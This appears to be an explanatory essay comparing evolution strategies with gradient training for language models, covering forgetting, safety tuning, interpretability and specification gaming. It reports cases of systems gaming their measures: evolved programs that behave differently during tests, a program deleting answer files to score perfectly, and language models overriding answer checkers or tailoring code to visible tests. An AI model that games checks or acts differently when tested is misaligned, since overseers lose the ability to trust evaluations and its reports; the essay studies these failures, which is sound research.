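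In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, ES run for 300 iterations scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher than GRPO on each of the four tasks. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found that ES-trained models could also solve a wider range of problems in at least one of several attempts. This differs from ordinary accuracy. Suppose one model always solves the same 60% of problems, while another can solve 80% of them but succeeds only half the time. The first is right more often on a single attempt, 60% against 40%, but with ten attempts the second solves nearly 80%. Testing a single answer to each question therefore reveals less about what the second model can do.

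Much of the research favourable to ES on language models comes from one company laboratory, Cognizant AI Lab, where Qiu and several co-authors work. The laboratory was also involved in the study of self-knowledge, which disclosed the hacked run. Abdi and colleagues are at the University of California, Berkeley, and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* comes from the University of Miami and Harvard. Both groups found that ES can learn a task well but does more damage to other abilities.

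### What a tuned model forgets

Abdi and colleagues tuned the Qwen model on Countdown and tested it during training on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. With ES, the model had almost reached its best Countdown score after about 200 iterations, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its earlier peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

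After 500 iterations, ES had also moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their original values as GRPO had. GRPO left around 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES changed most of them. Abdi and colleagues concluded that these large, widespread changes cause the forgetting. They acknowledge that they measured forgetting with only one other task and that a larger number of noisy copies would make the results more stable.

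This appears to conflict with the low KL divergence that Qiu and colleagues found. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* helps explain both results. The researchers tuned a Qwen model with four billion weights on four tasks, one after another, using 100 ES iterations per task. They gave GRPO no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why GRPO changed the model less. After each task, they measured how much the model's output probabilities had shifted on all four.

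| Training task | Task for measuring the shift | KL divergence, ES | KL divergence, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Countdown | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Mathematics | Yes-or-no questions about a text | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 1.10 | 0.07 |

After the first stage, ES had changed the model's Countdown answers slightly less than GRPO had, in line with the earlier result. But training on mathematics with ES also shifted the model's answers to questions about a text, while GRPO hardly changed those answers. Low divergence on the training task can therefore occur alongside a large change on other tasks. The chemistry result also shows that ES doesn't always have the lower divergence on the training task.

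Such shifts aren't always harmful. Over the four stages, the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. However, its score on an instruction-following test rose from 79.7% to 81.9% with ES and fell to 78.4% with GRPO.

The large weight changes come from the random movement in each ES update. If the movement were entirely random, the expected squared distance from the original weights after T updates would be

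E‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α²Td/N

where α is the step size, d the number of weights and N the number of noisy copies. In this experiment, α was 0.00075, d about four billion and N 30. For the 100 updates on Countdown, the formula gives a distance of 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. For all 400 updates it gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0 and 1.8. Yet models with weights partway between the two solutions worked about as well as either, as we would expect if ES had found a similar improvement and added a great deal of mostly harmless noise.

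The two methods may therefore threaten a model's guardrails in different ways. GRPO tends to change the behavior that the reward targets, so the main danger is a reward that favors bad behavior. With ES, random drift could also weaken or strengthen a model's refusals, even after the model has learned the task, and the effect could vary between runs. None of these forgetting experiments measured refusals, but they give reason to doubt that ES preserves behavior the reward doesn't target.

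### Anchoring the weights

Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) from Cognizant replied in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. They reproduced the forgetting on Countdown but argued that it is usually temporary and not peculiar to ES. In one run, a three-billion-weight model lost 8% of its HellaSwag accuracy over the first 300 iterations and later regained it. GRPO also caused considerable forgetting, mostly in school mathematics, when they trained the model on logic problems. Across all their combinations of tasks and models, the median change in other abilities was −2.5 points with ES and +0.3 with GRPO.

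The evidence that forgetting is temporary is mixed. At the end of three Countdown runs, HellaSwag accuracy was still 8.2 points below the original on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0. Some runs may recover while others don't, and the result of stopping at an arbitrary point depends partly on chance.

Their remedy is more convincing. If random drift causes the forgetting, then anything that limits the drift should reduce it. The formula for the expected distance suggests using more noisy copies. The cheaper alternative is to pull every weight slightly back toward its original value θ₀ after each update:

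θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

With α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, for example, each weight moves 0.5% of the way back per update. Useful changes can survive because the reward keeps reinforcing them, while random changes fade. The squared distance due to drift would level off at about what 100 updates without an anchor produce.

| Version of ES | Change in Countdown accuracy | Average change on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
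| 30 copies | +45.3 | −5.2 ± 4.7 |
| 128 copies | +48.6 | −0.6 ± 1.9 |
| 256 copies | +48.4 | +0.3 ± 1.8 |
| 30 copies with anchor | +43.8 | −1.0 ± 2.4 |

The changes are in percentage points, averaged over three runs. Both remedies removed most of the forgetting. Using 128 copies requires about four times as many tests per update. The anchor added only 1% to 2% to the running time but slightly reduced accuracy on Countdown.

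The experiment also revises Abdi and colleagues' explanation. Even with 256 copies, ES moved the weights more than ten times as far as GRPO, but the output probabilities on other tasks shifted by roughly the same amount. The size of the weight change therefore can't be the main factor, and Schweighofer and colleagues blame its randomness instead. They left for future work whether anchoring also preserves a model's safety training.

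### Tuning for safety

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, another Cognizant study, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used anchored ES to make VibeThinker-3B safer. Other developers had derived this small open model from Qwen2.5-3B and trained it to reason. On a test with harmful requests, the original Qwen model gave unsafe responses 10.5% of the time and VibeThinker 15.4%.

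The training set had only 30 prompts, half of them harmful. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded each response from 1 to 5. For harmless requests, the reward depended on how helpful the answer was. For harmful ones, it depended on how little help the model gave, and the final answer counted for 75% and the written reasoning before it for 25%. For example, a full refusal (grade 1) after reasoning that contained some harmful detail (grade 3) would earn 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

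During training, the model also received an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Without it, the noisy copies might all have given unsafe answers to the hardest prompts, and ES would have had no differences to select on. The researchers removed the instruction for the test, in which the model responded eight times to each of 200 harmful requests.

| Version of VibeThinker-3B | Unsafe responses | Change in points (95% interval) | Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems |
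|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 15.4% | | 93.0% |
| ES without anchor | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) | 91.5% |
| ES with anchor | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) | 88.0% |

Anchored ES removed about a third of the unsafe responses with almost no loss in mathematics, while GRPO made no clear difference. But Latif and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't isolate the optimizer. GRPO trained on 1,000 different prompts, because the researchers couldn't get a comparable result from it with smaller sets. It also generated 19,200 responses in training, compared with 90,000 for anchored ES.

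The whole experiment has other limits. Each method had only one training run, so the intervals don't cover differences between runs. Claude Opus 4.8 judged both the training and the test responses, and the researchers had already checked exploratory versions on the same test prompts. They also didn't test whether the tuned models refuse too many harmless requests.

The two versions of ES make a cleaner comparison, since they used the same prompts and settings apart from the anchor. Adding the anchor lowered the unsafe rate by 3.8 points (interval 1.6 to 6.1), even though it pulls the model back toward weights that were less safe. The anchor probably helps by removing random drift that would otherwise interfere with the learned refusals. Without it, the improvement from ES was too small to distinguish from chance, so the experiment offers more support for anchoring than for evolution.

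It also doesn't test the claim that ES preserves guardrails, because safety was the objective here. To test that claim, someone would have to tune one safe model for an unrelated skill, once with each method, using the same data and stopping at the same score, and then count the harmful requests each version answers. Such a test is worthwhile because VibeThinker had a higher unsafe rate than the model it came from.

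### Tests of goals and deception

None of these experiments compared the two kinds of training for goal misgeneralization, deception or emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The existing methods would be easy to adapt to test for these. For goal misgeneralization, researchers could train many warehouse robots with ES and PPO in buildings where the loading dock is always the brightest place, stop training at the same score, and then move the light away from the dock to see whether the robots go to the dock or the light.

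Because ES favours noise-tolerant weights, it could learn the wrong goal more or less often than PPO does. It might do so more often if a network needs only a few imprecise weights to follow the light but many precise ones to recognize a dock, and less often if recognizing the dock is the more robust solution. For emergent misalignment, the forgetting experiments suggest measuring many unrelated behaviours across several runs, since random drift could make a single ES run look unusually good or bad.

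## Inspection: what evolved and gradient-trained networks look like inside

Clune expected AI-generating algorithms to produce one very large black box, and Ecoffet and colleagues feared that existing interpretation tools wouldn't work on architectures invented by a search. One way to test whether evolution makes networks harder to understand is to train a network by gradients to do exactly what an evolved network does, then look inside both. In the best-known such comparison, the evolved networks were much easier to understand.

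### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder was a website where people bred images. Each image came from a CPPN, a network that returned a colour for every pixel. A user saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents. The program then combined the parents' networks if there were several, mutated the result using NEAT, and showed 15 offspring. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, recommend this approach for goals that are subjective or hard to express as a formula. Users could publish their images, and anyone could continue breeding from them. Over seven years, the site had more than 1,000 users and almost 10,000 images, according to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

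The users' choices replaced a fitness function, and the site as a whole had no target. A user breeding eggs could switch to teapots if a teapot appeared.

These networks are unusually easy to inspect. As *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) explains, each pixel is one input, so the image shows how the network behaves on all its inputs. Plotting a hidden unit's activity at every pixel also shows what that unit does. A language model has far too many possible inputs to plot this way.

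### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues took three Picbreeder networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and used gradient descent to train a new network to reproduce each image. They first tried to train the skull network's original layout from random weights, but all three attempts got stuck. They then converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation, adding units that pass a value along wherever a connection skipped layers. Finally, they gave this layered layout new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels. The skull it produced looked identical to the original.

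In the evolved network's hidden units, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. Most hidden units in the gradient-trained copy show irregular patchworks, and symmetry doesn't appear until the output.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the image. One weight in the evolved skull opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull appear to wink. Similar changes to the gradient-trained copy distort the image and break its symmetry. The evolved apple has a weight that only swings the stem from side to side. In the gradient-trained apple, a weight that changes the apple's size also alters the stem.

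*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* uses the term "fractured entangled representation" for the internal organization of a network trained by gradient descent to copy an evolved network's output. A representation is fractured if separate mechanisms do what one could do, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation.

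Suppose a network has to draw two eyes, at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. It could calculate x² and draw an eye wherever the result is close to 0.25. Changing 0.25 to 0.36 would move both eyes out to ±0.6. A fractured network might draw the same picture with separate units for each eye, so moving one eye would leave the other in place. If moving an eye also recoloured the jaw, the network would be entangled too.

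Both faults could make safety work harder. Someone who disabled a harmful mechanism in a fractured network might miss another that does the same job, and disabling one in an entangled network might also damage something useful.

Kumar and colleagues compared the networks by looking at pictures rather than by calculating a score for disorder. They chose the examples that showed each method at its best, but published all the others. They also checked whether the gradient-trained skull had orderly patterns spread over combinations of units. It looked only slightly tidier when viewed along the main directions in which the units' activity varied. When they changed random combinations of weights instead of single ones, the evolved skull still varied sensibly and the gradient-trained copy still fell apart. Copies built with ReLU, a more standard type of unit, were also disorderly.

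### Gradients, targets and people

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of gradients, because the networks' histories differed in other ways. Picbreeder's networks started small, grew gradually and had no target, while gradient training started with a full-sized network and optimized it directly to reproduce the skull. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and later images built on it.

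An older experiment suggests that searching without a target does more to prevent fracture than searching without gradients. Woolley and Stanley (2011) used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder images as explicit targets, without people choosing the parents. According to Kumar and colleagues, the resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. Size is only weak evidence of fracture, but these networks also evolved without gradients, so evolution alone apparently doesn't prevent it.

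Human choice is another possible cause. People tend to like symmetry, and they are more likely to continue a lineage whose offspring vary in interesting ways. A network in which one weight controls the whole mouth will produce better offspring than one in which most mutations ruin the face. Users may therefore have selected for the tidy structure that Kumar and colleagues later found.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models that process images and text made the choices instead of people. Changing the weights of a network bred this way to draw a skull altered the image fairly smoothly, and most of the results still resembled skulls, but no weights neatly controlled the eyes or mouth. People may therefore not be essential for producing networks that change this smoothly, although the models could still have passed on human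 taste from the pictures and text they learned from.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that gradient training can also produce orderly networks for these images, within a narrow range of depths and connection densities. The converted evolved skull network leaves many of its possible connections at zero, whereas the copy started with random weights on all of them, so some of the copy's disorder may be due to its dense wiring.

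| | Fixed target image | No fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Larger networks than the originals, a hint of fracture | Orderly networks with human choice, partly orderly with AI models choosing |
| Gradient training | Usually disorderly, but orderly with some architectures | No established method to test |

Filling the empty cell would help to separate the effect of gradients from that of the target.

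The differences seem to matter for later learning. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extended the comparison to networks that learn something new, and found that those with unified factored representations resisted losing what they had already learned. The three networks that Kumar and colleagues chose are not flukes, since a 2018 study had found that orderly networks were common on Picbreeder. But all this evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single image, and nobody has bred a language model in the same way.

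Kumar and colleagues argue that large models may be fractured too. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but always got ten when it added three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This suggests that it used different mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, which could mean that the mechanisms had merged or just that each had improved. As with the two skulls, correct output isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

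### Connection costs

Selection that penalizes connections can produce tidier networks without a person choosing them for tidiness. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) proposed that this explains why networks evolve modules, which are groups of units with many connections among themselves and few to other units.

Penalizing connections could help produce modular networks, as in the task of recognizing patterns in both halves of an eight-pixel image. With four hidden units, connecting every pixel to every unit takes 32 connections. If two units handle the left half and two handle the right, 16 are enough. When both networks are equally accurate, a fitness function that measures only accuracy scores them the same, while one that also penalizes connections favours the modular network.

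Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also led networks to combine modules in a hierarchy. These networks performed better and adapted faster to new environments. Without the cost, hierarchy didn't evolve even when the task was hierarchical.

Engineers can apply the same pressure in gradient training by adding a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero. Modularity may therefore depend more on what the score penalizes than on how the search works. Modules help an inspector only partly, because knowing that a module handles the left half of an image doesn't reveal what the module computes.

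### Cleaner neurons than expected

Until recently, many researchers thought individual neurons in gradient-trained language models were too tangled to study directly. In a well-known case from an image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained additional models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

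In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main examples. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied.

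Many neurons that seem to mix several jobs turn out to have extended one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron responds to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. It contributes "John" to both answers, since the tool is called John the Ripper. In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

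Other work supports studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as features from sparse autoencoders do, and that about 100 neurons control behaviour on a grammar task. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations among the specialized neurons of a 35-billion-weight model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. But they also found that some individual neurons have unrelated jobs.

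Large models may still be hard to understand as a whole. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear function, nobody can follow 286,000 by hand. The study didn't test the 90% estimate.

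These findings are stronger evidence against entanglement in language models than against fracture. A model could still have one clean set of neurons for counting stationery and another for counting animals. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. So a mechanism can be readable and still be spread too widely to remove easily.

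### Opacity in architectures that a search invents

Picbreeder's networks were clearer than their gradient-trained copies, while NEAT with a fixed target produced bloated ones, so these results don't support a general rule that evolved networks are harder to understand. They also don't show that evolution would make a large AI system clearer, since its designers would probably select for performance on tasks rather than have people choose each parent by eye, as in Picbreeder.

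Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Auditors could lose that tool if an AI-generating algorithm produced an architecture without comparable units. If these findings hold up, any extra opacity from such an algorithm would therefore matter more than Clune suggested.

Tuning an existing language model with an evolution strategy (ES) keeps its architecture and changes each weight only slightly, so neuron-based interpretability methods should still work. Comparing an ES-tuned model with a GRPO-tuned one would be an easy way to check whether the random drift from ES makes neurons harder to interpret.

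It is much harder to say how interpretable a network with a new architecture will be. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, an older image model, shows how much the design can matter. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. The engineers hadn't been trying to make networks easier to interpret, so a search that selects only for performance might also make them easier or harder to interpret by accident. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) points out that we don't know whether Goodfire's methods apply to the unpublished architectures that AI companies use now.

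Designers could include clarity in the fitness function. Tigges and colleagues, for instance, test whether a written description of a neuron predicts when it will fire, and a search could favour architectures that do well on that test. But it could also find architectures whose neurons are easy to describe because the important computation happens elsewhere, such as in a memory that the test doesn't cover. Researchers would then still not understand the system, despite its high clarity score.

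## Case reports: evolved solutions that met the measure and missed the aim

For decades, researchers who evolve programs, networks and simulated creatures shared stories about fitness functions that went wrong, mostly by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of these stories. The organizers sent a call to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose what they called a "greatest hits" collection. The people who had run the experiments supplied the accounts and became co-authors.

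The collection has four categories. In the first, the fitness function rewards something other than what the experimenter wanted. In the second, the search exploits a bug in software or hardware. The third contains legitimate solutions that were better than anyone expected, and the fourth contains results that resemble something in nature, such as the parasites in Tierra. Many of the cases involve evolved programs or bodies, not just neural networks.

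### Six cases

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, with small neural networks controlling the joints. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. A tall body starts with more potential energy, and falling turns that energy into speed without any coordinated movement. Sims removed the loophole by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

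Peter Krcah had similar trouble when breeding creatures to jump. The first fitness function measured the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached, so some creatures scored well by being tall and standing still. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores went up almost tenfold, but the creatures still weren't jumping. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and as they fell head first, the foot of the pole swung up.

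Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that learned during their own lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. They changed the poisonous objects at random in each generation so that evolution couldn't build in the answers. But the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do well by eating every second object. Randomizing the order solved the problem. Evolution, the outer loop, was supposed to select good learners, but its score didn't distinguish them from networks that used this trick. Gradient training in the outer loop could have found the same shortcut.

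The GenProg system repairs faulty software by evolving its code. In one experiment, a program's fitness depended on how closely its output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing. Because the whole population shared those files, the other programs then got full marks too.

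Charles Ofria's case looks the most like deception. He was studying how small self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

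Ofria then gave the test environment the same mixture of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

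The system deleted programs that copied themselves fast in the test, so the only fast copiers left were those that copied more slowly there. None of these programs had to understand the test. Any training method that penalizes a behaviour only in recognizable tests creates the same pressure to behave differently in them.

The last case was useful. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find many ways for a six-legged robot to walk, so that it could switch gaits if damaged. MAP-Elites sorted the gaits into a map by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the cell with 0% for all six feet would stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. With such a map, a damaged robot could adapt in under two minutes.

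Krcah's creatures also scored well by turning upside down. That was a failure because Krcah wanted them to jump, whereas Cully and colleagues wanted any gait that worked. Neither score reflected this difference in aims.

### The Q*bert bug

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found an exploit in a deep network with about 1.7 million weights. They trained networks on eight Atari games with a simple evolution strategy (ES) from the 1970s. Each round, the ES tested 798 noisy copies of the central weights for one episode each, selected the 50 best, and moved the central weights by a weighted average of the noise in those 50. For comparison, they also ran their own implementation of OpenAI's ES.

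One of the games was Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms while avoiding enemies. The table shows the results *Back to Basics* reports for three training runs with each method, averaged over 30 test games per run.

| Training run | Simple ES | OpenAI's ES |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Second | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Third | 5,137 | 4,300 |

The previous record was about 24,000. In the best run, the agent completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink and the game kept adding points without moving on to the second level, until the score was close to a million at the time limit. This happened in eight of the 30 test games. The other 22 ended with low scores, so the standard deviation, 433,050, was larger than the average score.

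The way this algorithm ranks the copies helps explain how a trick that works in only about a quarter of games can survive selection. A score near a million always ranks near the top, so if 50 of the 798 copies (about 6%) trigger the bug, they alone determine the update.

The bug appeared in one of three runs on one of eight games. OpenAI's version didn't produce it, but with only three runs for each method, that could easily be chance.

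The simple ES also found another way to collect points without finishing the level. The agent waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy earned it a new one, so it could repeat the cycle. Lehman and colleagues say a known bug prevented the game from counting the lost life. The two accounts differ on whether the strategy was legal or exploited a bug, although Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-authored both papers.

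### The same loopholes in reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) described a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. An agent trained with reinforcement learning instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

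In 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, announced a list of such cases in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Specification gaming is much the same as reward hacking, and Krakovna explicitly included both reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms. A 2024 version of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, about 25 of which involve evolution.

Another case closely resembles Krcah's. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

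A recent case resembles GenProg's deleted files. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), language models trained with reinforcement learning learned to override the program that checked their answers. They also cheated more on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, by writing code tailored to the visible tests. The open model Qwen3-8B cheated on HumanEval at a rate of 3% after initial training on examples and 17% after reinforcement learning.

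| Loophole | Evolutionary search | Gradient-based reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the lowest part by turning over | Krcah's creatures swung a foot into the air | A robot arm flipped a Lego block |
| Repeating a small gain | The Q\*bert agent kept luring enemies off the edge | The CoastRunners boat circled in a lagoon |
| Getting past walls | Robots in the video game NERO wiggled up them | An agent playing Sonic slipped through them |
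| Faulty physics | Sims's swimmers gained speed by twitching | Agents playing hide-and-seek launched themselves upward from ramps |
| Misleading an evaluation | Ofria's programs stopped copying during tests | A robot hand hovered in front of a camera and seemed to grasp an object |
| Tampering with a test | A program deleted the answer files | Language models overrode the checker |

The robot hand is the loosest match. It exploited the camera's angle, whereas Ofria's programs changed their behaviour when they received the test's inputs.

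### Failures found under only one method

Some evolved circuits have no close counterpart among the gradient-based cases on the list. Adrian Thompson evolved the connections of a reconfigurable chip until it could distinguish two frequencies. The circuit relied on quirks of that particular chip and worked only at the laboratory's temperature. When Thompson disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because those parts had affected it electromagnetically. Another evolved circuit was supposed to generate an oscillating signal but became a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

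Evolution is well suited to designing a chip's wiring because the wiring has no usable gradient. But a network trained by gradient-based reinforcement learning could also choose the connections by trial and error and receive the same score for the result. Such exploits may therefore be more common in evolution because of what people use it to design, rather than because gradient methods rule them out.

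Bloat, the buildup of code that does nothing, depends more directly on how evolution works. When researchers began to evolve computer programs, the programs kept growing and filled up with such code. Mutation and crossover usually damage a working program. In a program of ten essential lines, every change hits something essential. Adding 90 useless lines reduces that to one change in ten, so the program's offspring are more likely to work as well as it did. Over time, the extra code slowed the search and made improvements rarer.

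In another experiment, populations that could evolve their own mutation rates stopped mutating entirely. This protected the current programs but prevented later adaptation. Ordinary gradient training doesn't create this pressure because it doesn't reproduce a system through random, mostly harmful changes. Bloat could matter for safety if people tried to remove a bad behaviour by further evolution, because a population that had become resistant to mutation might be slow to lose it.

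A behaviour that reduces fitness can also persist because it is tied to a useful one. In a digital model of bacteria, some populations kept producing a substance that helped their neighbours even after the fitness penalty for making it became large. The genes for producing it overlapped with genes essential for metabolism, so mutations could rarely remove one without damaging the other. A neural network in which unwanted and useful behaviours share parameters could pose the same difficulty, whichever method produced it.

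In *Countdown-Code*, a gradient-trained language model's cheating spread from one set of programming tasks to another. None of the evolved cases shows anything similar, perhaps because a program evolved by GenProg does only one task, while a language model can attempt many. Tuning a language model with ES might produce the same spread.

The two methods therefore have very similar records on misspecified scores. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to errors in specifying the task, not to flaws in the learning algorithm. In an example from Lehman that involves no algorithm, a French colonial programme in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying people for rat tails, and people began farming rats.

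### Why the cases can't provide a rate

A case can show how a failure happens, but estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many experiments went as planned. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, but nobody knows how many experiments lie behind the 90 submissions, and the organizers deliberately picked the most striking ones. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how common such surprises are.

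Krakovna's list has the same problem. About 40% of its entries involve evolution, but this may not mean that evolved systems are unusually prone to gaming, because 14 of those 25 entries cite the 2018 collection. Without them, the share would be 11 out of 48, or 23%. Publicity also affects the total, since the discussion under *Specification gaming examples in AI* mentions new submissions after the list attracted attention.

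Unreported cases distort the record in the other direction. Krcah replaced a fitness function and Ofria changed the test twice, and many researchers would have published only the final version. The same thing happens in reinforcement learning, where, according to Booth, Knox and colleagues, experts typically design detailed reward functions through ad hoc trial and error. It's unclear which field leaves more cases unreported.

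Many of the exploits also depended on crude simulators. One simulator of soft robots took longer time steps when a robot had fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and these robots sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate across the floor. How often such exploits occur depends on the quality of the simulator as well as on the search.

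Krakovna and colleagues reply that simulator bugs are relevant to the real world because they come from a designer's mistaken assumptions, which can occur anywhere. A system for optimizing traffic, for example, might exploit a security hole in the routing software that its designers hadn't considered. This is a good reason to treat the cases as warnings, but it doesn't let us infer how common they are elsewhere from how common they were in old simulators.

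Newer studies do measure rates, though for language models trained with gradients. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with opportunities to cheat and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of about 88%, without reducing success on the tasks. Cawley (December 2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat.

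Models trained with gradients differ greatly from one another, so a fair comparison with evolution needs matched training, as in the experiment with short answers.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains coding models to satisfy a leaky checker and uses a strict checker only to audit the results. If 80% of programs passed the leaky checker and 65% passed the strict one, at least 15% would have passed the leaky checker without a valid solution. Researchers could run the same audit on evolved programs, which would add a measured rate to the existing anecdotes.

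### What safety researchers gained

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the cable that stops an aircraft on a carrier's deck. The controllers soon earned perfect scores by applying a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero. Feldt later proposed using evolution to find software bugs, and this work influenced search-based software engineering.

Reinforcement learning also produced early cases. In 1998, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned rewards for approaching a goal but received no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. The 2018 collection and Krakovna's list later brought together many of these scattered cases. The collection explicitly linked misspecified fitness functions to reward hacking and AI alignment, two years after Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking as a general problem in machine learning.

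The cases gave safety researchers concrete examples. One reader of Krakovna's list called it a valuable shortcut for explaining safety problems, as a "proof of concept" of something going wrong. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also presented specification gaming to policymakers.

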